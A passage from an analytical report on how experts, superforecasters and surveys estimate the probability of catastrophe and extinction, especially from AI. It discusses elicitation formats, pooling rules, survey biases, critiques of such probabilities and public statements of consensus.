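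Participants made forecasts in four stages. They first worked alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their answers. Next the organisers merged teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other, and finally each team saw other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, and each person also received a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events.

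The organisers set aside money to reward accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. They could not do this for 2100, because few people care about a small payment so far in the future. For those questions, they asked participants for their own view, unpaid, and separately paid them for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive. But that experiment used short-range questions, and predicting a group's answer is only useful if the group knows something about the subject. Participants could also win cash prizes if their teammates voted their comments the most useful.

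The table shows the median forecasts for 2100, from the interview and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. For a specific cause, "experts" means those who worked on that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
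| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts' probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear causes. The two groups agreed only on natural causes, for which astronomers and geologists have a long record. Karger took this agreement as a sign that experts do not simply give higher numbers for everything. But people who gave a high figure for one man-made risk tended to give high figures for the others, so a general view of how fragile the world is may have influenced many of the answers.

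Nobody in this table called the risk from AI negligible. With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% comes to about 30 million expected deaths.

Four months of argument did little to bring the two groups together. At the first stage, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 6% among experts on AI and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Even this small change may not have come from persuasion. Karger noted that news about AI safety during the tournament might have reassured people. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the later medians came from a different mix of people.

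Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's view. They found this easier to explain if people look for support for what they already believe when events are unlikely to prove them wrong than if participants were weighing evidence methodically. In support, they noted that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Some participants had a simpler explanation, complaining that comment threads were a poor place for a complicated argument and that replies could take more than a week.

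A second project tested whether better discussion would narrow the disagreement. It brought together 22 people, half chosen because they were worried about AI and half because they were sceptical. The worried group initially put the chance of a disaster by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each participant spent 50 to 100 hours on the project. Karger thought they understood one another's arguments well by the end, but their estimates had barely changed. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. The best question they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

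Much of their disagreement was about timing. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. This outcome included halving the population as well as extinction, so the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, someone who knew only the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% might easily have thought that they saw no serious danger in AI.

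### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

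Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. The largest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Faster progress in language models made all four results more likely, so it would be fairer to count this as one large mistake about the speed of progress than as four. The superforecasters' figures would imply about one chance in 32,000 of all four happening only if the results were independent.

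By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

Individual participants also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favours these methods. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change.

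The organisers had hoped the scores would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but they found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimate of any long-term risk. This record therefore cannot help a reader choose between 3% and 0.38%, let alone support a probability of one in a million, which is far too low for 38 questions to test.

### How the form of a question changes the answer

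The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, at 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. They then surveyed the same sample again, asking for answers in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages. This time they gave ten examples of known probabilities, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and a one-in-10-million chance that a random newborn will become US president.

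The median estimate of the probability of extinction fell to one in 15 million, and that of extinction from AI fell to one in 30 million. The expected number of deaths from extinction fell from 400 million to about 530. No new evidence about AI, war or disease had appeared in between.

Because the organisers changed the format and added examples at the same time, the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. In a later survey they removed the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. These people may have meant "very unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to fit. If so, neither 5% nor one in 15 million measures how strongly they expected extinction.

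As of September 2024, the Institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the public's answer fell by a factor of 750,000, so a much smaller effect could still be very large. If the new format reduced the superforecasters' 1% by a factor of 1,000, to one in 100,000, there would still be 80,000 expected deaths, far above Kent's limit of one.

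Estimates given as ordinary percentages may run too high for rare events. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0% or 100%, partly because someone whose true estimate is near zero has far more room to err upwards than downwards. The tournament's answers on natural extinction fit this pattern. A 0.004% chance by 2100 is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 50 to 500 times the asteroid risk implied by astronomers' figures, though other natural disasters, such as volcanic eruptions, may account for some of the difference.

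Other ways of presenting a risk lower people's estimates of it. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) studied a finding that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the separate probability of every path that leads to it. They reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a few people who gave extremely low answers. A safety review presents risk in this form when it lists several routes to disaster with a small probability beside each.

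How to treat a tiny forecast depends on whether it is more likely to be too high or too low. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, an online discussion of the Institute's plans, considers forecasters who may be unable to tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. One proposal is to treat the lower figure as the higher one. A commenter objected that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, because they so rarely think about anything that improbable. The objection may be right about casual answers from the public, but it is less convincing for a safety assessor, who has often multiplied several small numbers together, as Fouchier did, and can reach a figure far below anything in ordinary experience without finding it strange.

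Researchers can study this problem with events whose frequencies they already know. In the interview, Karger asked his host for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he gave her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. Pavel Atanasov was then leading a larger experiment to compare ways of asking such questions, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some produced more accurate answers than others. Success would show that a method helps people express small probabilities for events with known frequencies. Karger acknowledged that it is a big step from there to extinction from AI, which has no frequency.

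### Combining experts who disagree

If nine experts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million and a tenth puts it at 10%, the pooled figure depends almost entirely on which average the analyst uses.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result | Expected deaths among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1) ÷ 10 | about 1% | 80 million |
| Geometric mean | (10⁻⁵⁴ × 10⁻¹) to the power 1/10 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 25,000 |
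| Median | middle of the ranked answers | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |

The argument for the mean is the same as for Ord and colleagues' formula. If the analyst cannot tell which expert is right and gives each a one-in-ten chance, the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1%. The dissenter's estimate corresponds to P(X | ¬A), the risk if the majority's argument has failed. Cooke also uses the mean, weighting experts by their performance. The drawback is that one careless or mischievous person in a panel of ten can raise the result to as much as 10%.

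A single outlier can't move the median far. Taking the median also improved accuracy on the tournament's near-term questions. But the median ignores how high a minority's estimates are, which matters for a catastrophe. If six of the ten experts said one in a million and four said 10%, the median would be one in a million. If one of the six switched to 10%, it would jump to about 5%.

The geometric mean responds to proportional changes in each expert's answer, so moving one answer from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ has the same effect as moving it from 1% to 10%. This seems reasonable when people disagree by factors of ten. Supporters also value a property called external Bayesianity. If all the experts learn the same new fact, a suitably scaled geometric pool gives the same answer whether the analyst combines their views before or after they take the fact into account. The arithmetic mean lacks this property.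 However, a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so one overconfident expert can override all the others. Several superforecasters in the tournament answered zero to questions about extinction.

Colson and Cooke compared rules for combining experts' probabilities, using an example in which one expert says 1% and another says 99%. The mean is 50% and the geometric mean about 10%. The harmonic mean, which comes from averaging the reciprocals, is about 2%. Analysts often use a form of harmonic pooling without realising it, by averaging the experts' percentiles instead of their probabilities. The resulting ranges tend to be too narrow, and failed the 5% calibration test in 18 of the 33 studies. This is a good reason to avoid averaging percentiles for ordinary quantities, but no study has tested any of the rules at probabilities of one in a million.

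Morgan asks whether an analyst should combine the judgements at all, and in this example there is a strong case against it. None of the experts believes the risk is 1%, and a figure of one in a million leaves out a qualified panel member's view that the danger is serious. Neither figure shows whether the nine experts have separate arguments or all rely on the same calculation.

Anyone who wants to call the risk negligible therefore has to account for the tenth expert's dissent. If that expert has a chance *w* of being right, the dissent adds 0.1 × *w* to the risk. To add no more than one in a million, *w* must be no more than one in 100,000. To add less than one expected death, *w* must be less than about one in 800 million. Ten or 20 test questions could not justify that much confidence that the expert is wrong, even if the expert did badly on all of them.

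If nine of ten experts consider a risk negligible and the tenth puts it at 10%, the panel needs to examine the dissenter's reasons before calling the risk negligible. The dissenter may have been thinking of a broader kind of catastrophe, in which case a discussion like the one in the IDEA protocol could clear up the disagreement in minutes. The dissenter may also have made an error and accept the correction once someone points it out. Or the dissenter may have noticed a mechanism that the others left out. The best response then is to assume the mechanism is real and show that it would still do no harm, as Giddings and Mangano did for black holes that never evaporate. If the dissenter has heard all this and still says 10%, the panel should publish both figures with the reasons for each, and state that only nine of its members consider the risk negligible.

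## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Elicitation panels and forecasting tournaments take weeks or months and involve at most a few hundred people. A survey can reach thousands, but most respondents spend only a few minutes on it, and nobody tests their calibration beforehand. Surveys about AI have given very different impressions of what experts think. In several of them, the median probability of a global disaster was between 2% and 25%. In another, only about 3% of researchers named such a disaster as their greatest worry.

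### The 2026 surveys

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This does not show how likely they think a disaster is. A researcher might want to slow down because they think the chance of disaster is 50%, or because they think even a 1% chance is too high.

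The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does collect probabilities. It is a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also organised the persuasion tournament. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered an earlier survey. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists. The others were economists, industry professionals and policy think tank staff.

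The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Institute asked panelists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians and the minimum expected deaths each implies, calculated by multiplying the median by 800 million, a tenth of the present population.

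| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Expected deaths, at least | Rapid progress | Expected deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 640,000 | 1% | 8 million |
| 2050 | 1% | 8 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 2100 | 2% | 16 million | 10% | 80 million |

To get an overall forecast from these, one needs the probability that progress will be rapid. The Institute had asked about this in an unusual way, by having panelists predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The average expert answered 23%, and the Institute at first reported this as a plain probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a critic objected, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* recounts. The difference matters, because an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also answer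 23%. If we treat the figure as a probability anyway, and count everything else as slow, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is

(0.23 × 10%) + (0.77 × 2%) ≈ 3.8%.

This is only a rough guide, since medians from a group do not combine in the way one person's probabilities do.

A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders produced much higher figures. The respondents were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the prevention of human extinction. The organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. Nobody gave an answer below 5%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so these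 figures cover every cause.

### The older and larger surveys

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that did not ask for probabilities. In June and July 2024, the team, at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One question was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, from about 126 people.

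The best-known probability comes from an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. They asked some of these researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who received this version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

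The spread of answers is more informative than the 5% that newspapers reported. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the middle 90% of those 1,321 answers as running from 0% to 70%, so at least one researcher in 20 answered zero or very close to it, and at least one in 20 answered 70% or more. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or higher.

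These answers are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. AI Impacts, the research group that conducted the survey, ran another round in 2024 and said the results were coming soon, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

### Different outcomes and different people

The medians do not measure the same thing.

| Respondents | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
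| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | to 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | to 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | no limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control over AI | no limit | 10% |

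An AI disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest in charge would count under LEAP's question but none of the others. If AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, that would count under the other questions but not LEAP's. People also disagree about what "disempowerment" means. One Summit attendee would not apply the term to a future in which human preferences still had a major influence. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

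Experts' estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) describes a separate exercise in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for the probability and severity of harm. Those ratings cover present-day harms as well as catastrophes, so they are not comparable with extinction probabilities.

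The 2023 median of 5% covers both extinction and disempowerment, which people may survive, so it cannot be converted into expected deaths. But if extinction made up only a hundredth of that 5%, expected deaths among 8 billion people would still be 4 million.

Survey results may depend even more on who answers than on the definition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event began, the median answer was already in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The paper attributes the gap largely to self-selection, though the new wording, the use of ranges and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed.

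The Summit survey has the same problem, but worse. Many attendees work on preventing extinction because they already considered it a serious danger, and the organisers acknowledged this bias. Selection can also lower the figures. A researcher who came to believe that AI would probably end humanity might leave the field and so be missing from later surveys of people who publish AI papers.

### How the wording changes the answer

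Grace's team randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the extinction question, which isolates the effect of wording. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind. Another asked only about cases in which humans could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it cannot be more probable, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Describing a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

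AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the typical researcher's concern does not depend on a quirk of phrasing, since every version of the question produced a median of at least 5%. That is fair if the wording changes answers only by a factor of two. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, asking college graduates for a "1 in X" answer and giving them examples of rare events lowered their median by nearly six orders of magnitude.

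AI Impacts has several replies to that experiment. Nobody appears to have repeated it. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers, although they had presumably had more time to compare the danger with other rare events.

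These replies make it unlikely that researchers who wrote 5% meant one in a million. They are less useful for interpreting the lowest answers. AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This doesn't affect the median, but those answers matter most for judging whether a risk is negligible. A researcher who writes 0% may mean one in 300 or one in 10¹⁵. Forecasters in the persuasion tournament could give more exact answers. Excluding seven answers of zero, the middle 90% of their probabilities for extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%.

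### The people who did not answer

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. About half of those who answered gave a probability of 5% or more, which is about 7.5% of everyone contacted. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 7.5%, if none of the others would have gone that high, to about 92.5%, if all of them would have.

Neither extreme is plausible, and AI Impacts took several steps to reduce the bias. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so most people could not have based their decision to reply on their views about extinction. AI Impacts also offered $50 and sent many reminders. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance when extinction came up. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, so their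 underrepresentation would raise the figures slightly. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would lower the figures.

The best check on whether worried activists skewed the result used a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was again 5%, so worried activists can't explain the headline figure. But because people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else, it is also hard to attribute that answer to expert knowledge.

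The UCL survey had a lower response rate than the 15% AI Impacts reported for its own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the UCL survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed. The 7.6% figure is the fairer comparison because AI Impacts' 15% includes everyone who entered any response. The UCL team offered no payment and expected some self-selection by people who like answering such questions.

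Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is one of the researchers missing from the 2023 figures. He declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Some asked respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also thought the survey concentrated on how much to worry, whereas policymakers need a careful analysis of each risk, which he doubted most respondents had done.

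Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction or what it would be able to do. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally does not do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that busy senior people would be under-represented for the same reason.

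Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that the public should know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. The questions in the table above also did not include the assumption about future machines that Dietterich objected to, which weakens his objection. A separate question about "extremely bad outcomes" did include it, and its median answer was also 5%.

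Dietterich's doubt about whether respondents had analysed the risk is harder to answer, and AI Impacts largely concedes it. The group calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Dietterich's refusal to take part is also an example of the bias AI Impacts was trying to measure, because his reason was connected with his opinions. When AI Impacts asked people who declined the 2024 survey why they had done so, two of the 12 who replied gave reasons of this kind, but 12 replies are too few to show how common such reasons are.

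### Why failing to mention a risk is different from dismissing it

Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the UCL answers, took them as evidence in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that AI researchers are not especially concerned about extinction. She is right that few researchers put extinction first and that reports about AI "doomers" give a poor picture of what most researchers worry about, but this does not show that they consider the risk negligible.

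The UCL survey and the 2023 survey could both be accurate, because the UCL question asked for only one worry. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and a 90% chance of flooding elections with false information in the next few years. She might well name misinformation, because it is nearer and more likely. The UCL team would then count her among the 97% who did not mention existential risk, although her 5% estimate equals the median in the 2023 survey.

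The categories also overlap. Another 4.0% of answers concerned the control of AI or its alignment with human values, and 1.0% concerned human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 8.4% of the answers. Some respondents who wrote about malicious use may have had mass killing in mind, but Karanam notes that few of them gave details. Only 1.4% of respondents, or about 52 people, said that nothing about AI worried them, and they were not asked for a probability either.

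General optimism about AI does not show that researchers consider catastrophic risk negligible. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents were optimistic but still far from thinking the danger negligible.

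O'Donovan's team argues that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The range from 0% to 70% does show that variety, but a newspaper that prints only the median hides it. Open questions are better for learning what researchers have on their minds, but finding out whether they consider a particular risk negligible requires asking them about that risk.

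### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard all such probabilities. They considered estimates based on past events, on theory and on personal judgement. No past events resemble an AI takeover closely enough to serve as a reference class, as accidents among similar drivers do for an insurer. Nobody has a theory of how AI and society will interact that is comparable to the laws of physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. And nobody can check whether a forecaster's personal judgement is well calibrated about an event that has never happened.

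They also argued that a democratic government that restricts what people may do must give them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's unexplained estimate of 10% is not such a reason. They recommended policies that would be worthwhile whatever the level of risk, even if it was negligible. They opposed restrictions on AI development, which they thought would probably increase the danger.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, answered in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who forecasts AI progress accurately. She wanted to use probabilities alongside scenarios and verbal predictions. Such tracking works for questions that resolve within a few years but helps much less with extinction, because accuracy on the persuasion tournament's early questions was almost uncorrelated with forecasters'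 long-term estimates.

AI Impacts' stronger reply is that a government cannot avoid guessing. Deciding to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on how large its harms and benefits will be, even if no one writes down a number. The guesses of many informed people may be poor, but they are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official is in charge.

A rough probability can also be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a safety measure would halve the chance of extinction, at a cost that society considers as bad as 1,000 deaths. With 8 billion people alive, it is worth adopting if the chance of extinction exceeds

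1,000 ÷ (0.5 × 8 × 10⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in 4 million. For this decision it makes no difference whether the risk is 0.4% or 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that nobody knows whether a given measure would halve the risk, leave it alone or increase it. That is a good reason to study the measure, but it applies equally to their own claim that restrictions would probably increase the danger.

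Their criticism also applies to anyone who says that the risk is close to zero. If there is no reference class, no adequate theory and no record of calibrated forecasts, a figure of one in a billion is as unsupported as 10%. Saying that the chance is below one in a billion is in one respect harder to defend, because it rules out every value from 0.01% to 50%, a range that someone who admits to knowing little might give. Ruling those values out would take evidence as strong as the collider physicists had from white dwarfs. Narayanan and Kapoor did not claim that the risk was negligible. Their political argument concerns who has to justify a restriction, and a rule about the burden of proof does not change how likely a disaster is.

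### What a survey could show about a negligible risk

Imagine the most reassuring result possible. A future survey puts the extinction question to 1,321 randomly chosen researchers, all of them reply, and all of them answer zero. By the rule of three, up to 3 ÷ 1,321, or 0.23%, of the whole profession could still disagree. Suppose those dissenters put the risk at 10%, and that any researcher is as likely to be right as any other. They would add

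0.0023 × 0.1 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴

to the probability of extinction, or about 1.8 million expected deaths. To bring this below one death, the survey would need about 2.4 billion respondents.

If one researcher did dissent, a large survey would leave open how much weight to give that answer, just as a panel of ten would.

Even if a survey reached every AI researcher, they could all be wrong for the same reason. Kauk gives an example of close agreement that is weak evidence. He put the 2023 extinction question to 241 AI language models, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers were much closer together than the human researchers' had been. But the models had been trained on overlapping collections of text, which probably included published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk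 therefore does not treat their answers as independent judgements. Researchers who read the same papers and headlines are not fully independent either.

Surveys are much better at refuting a claim of agreement. Grace's group points out that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the 2023 answers showed this to be false. The respondents do not need to be well calibrated for this purpose, and a 15% response rate is enough, because more than 1,000 qualified people answered 5% or more to some version of the question. The same data refute the opposite claim, that all AI researchers see a serious danger, since some answered zero.

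An assessor would need to know why some researchers answered zero to judge whether they are right. Some may think that machines will never become capable enough, and others that people would switch off a dangerous system in time. Each of these arguments could be checked, but a percentage entered in a 15-minute survey does not include them. Dietterich proposed paying for research that assesses each risk carefully, which would cost more than a survey but could give the people who answered 0% and those who answered 70% specific arguments to debate.

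## Public statements and claims of consensus about AI risk

Only people who agree with an open letter sign it, whereas a survey also reaches researchers who disagree. A long list of signatures therefore shows that many people hold a view, but not what share of their profession does. It can still be evidence that the view is correct, if the signatories would probably have reached a different conclusion had the view been false.

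### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that outsiders who cannot check a claim may accept it on the basis of expert agreement when the experts' knowledge best explains that agreement. This requires ruling out other explanations, such as luck, a bias that all the experts share, or a decision to hide their differences.

Experts sometimes hide their differences. In a 1956 report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences, leading geneticists concealed major disagreements among themselves about how much radiation was safe. Miller, citing research by John Beatty, says they feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if geneticists did not present a united front, and that they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty. CERN had a similar worry about the public when it told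 officials to call the risk from its collider zero.

Miller proposes three conditions for trusting a consensus. The experts must mean the same thing by the claim and share standards of evidence. The evidence must come from varied methods that all seem to support the claim. The experts must be socially diverse, with different backgrounds, interests and funding. He illustrates the need for diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Several kinds of study support the claim, but tobacco companies paid for all of them, so the funding explains the agreement better than the experts' knowledge does.

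Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they are free to dissent. Soviet biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity risked being sent to a labour camp, so their colleagues' support for it was worthless as evidence. A consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, and unanimity would be surprising in a large group. If each of 100 experts independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6%.

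People with different motives can agree on something false. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when bacteria caused most of them. Three separate pressures favoured this mistake. An eminent scientist had published a paper that seemed to refute the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

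An expert's endorsement of a claim adds more evidence if they reached their opinion independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, each independent endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true, so ten endorsements multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of the ten experts simply follow the first, the ten endorsements only double the odds.

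Most experts are neither fully independent nor disciples. Suppose *n* of them estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation *r*, which is zero if the errors are unrelated and one if they are identical. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of only 0.1, ten experts are worth about five independent ones, 100 are worth nine, and no number of experts is ever worth more than ten. Once a letter has 100 signatures from people who read the same papers and talk to one another, thousands more add very little.

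Miller points out that dependence can also make a group more reliable, because scientists who divide up the work and criticise one another's results usually do better than people working alone. If signatories all rely on one argument, their agreement is much stronger evidence when several of them have looked for mistakes in it.

### What the main statements say

The best-known statement about AI risk is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. According to the text in Noema, reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

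The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of ending humanity could sign it, and so could someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000, since that still implies 800,000 expected deaths. The signatories agree about priorities but may agree on little else. Like the 2023 survey answers, their signatures show that experts do not unanimously consider the risk negligible.

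In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with advanced technology, published a more demanding statement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The ban would last until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed, including Prince Harry. The institute says it published the statement to publicize how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

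Signatures from the public are good evidence of public support, which is one of the statement's two tests, but they are little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence would be. The statement also doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. A scientist who would accept a 1% chance of extinction and one who would accept only one in a billion can both sign, but they would later disagree about whether the ban should end. A "broad scientific consensus" may also need to meet Miller's conditions. If it consisted mainly of AI company employees who relied on the same safety tests, it would resemble the imaginary consensus on passive smoking.

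More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe.

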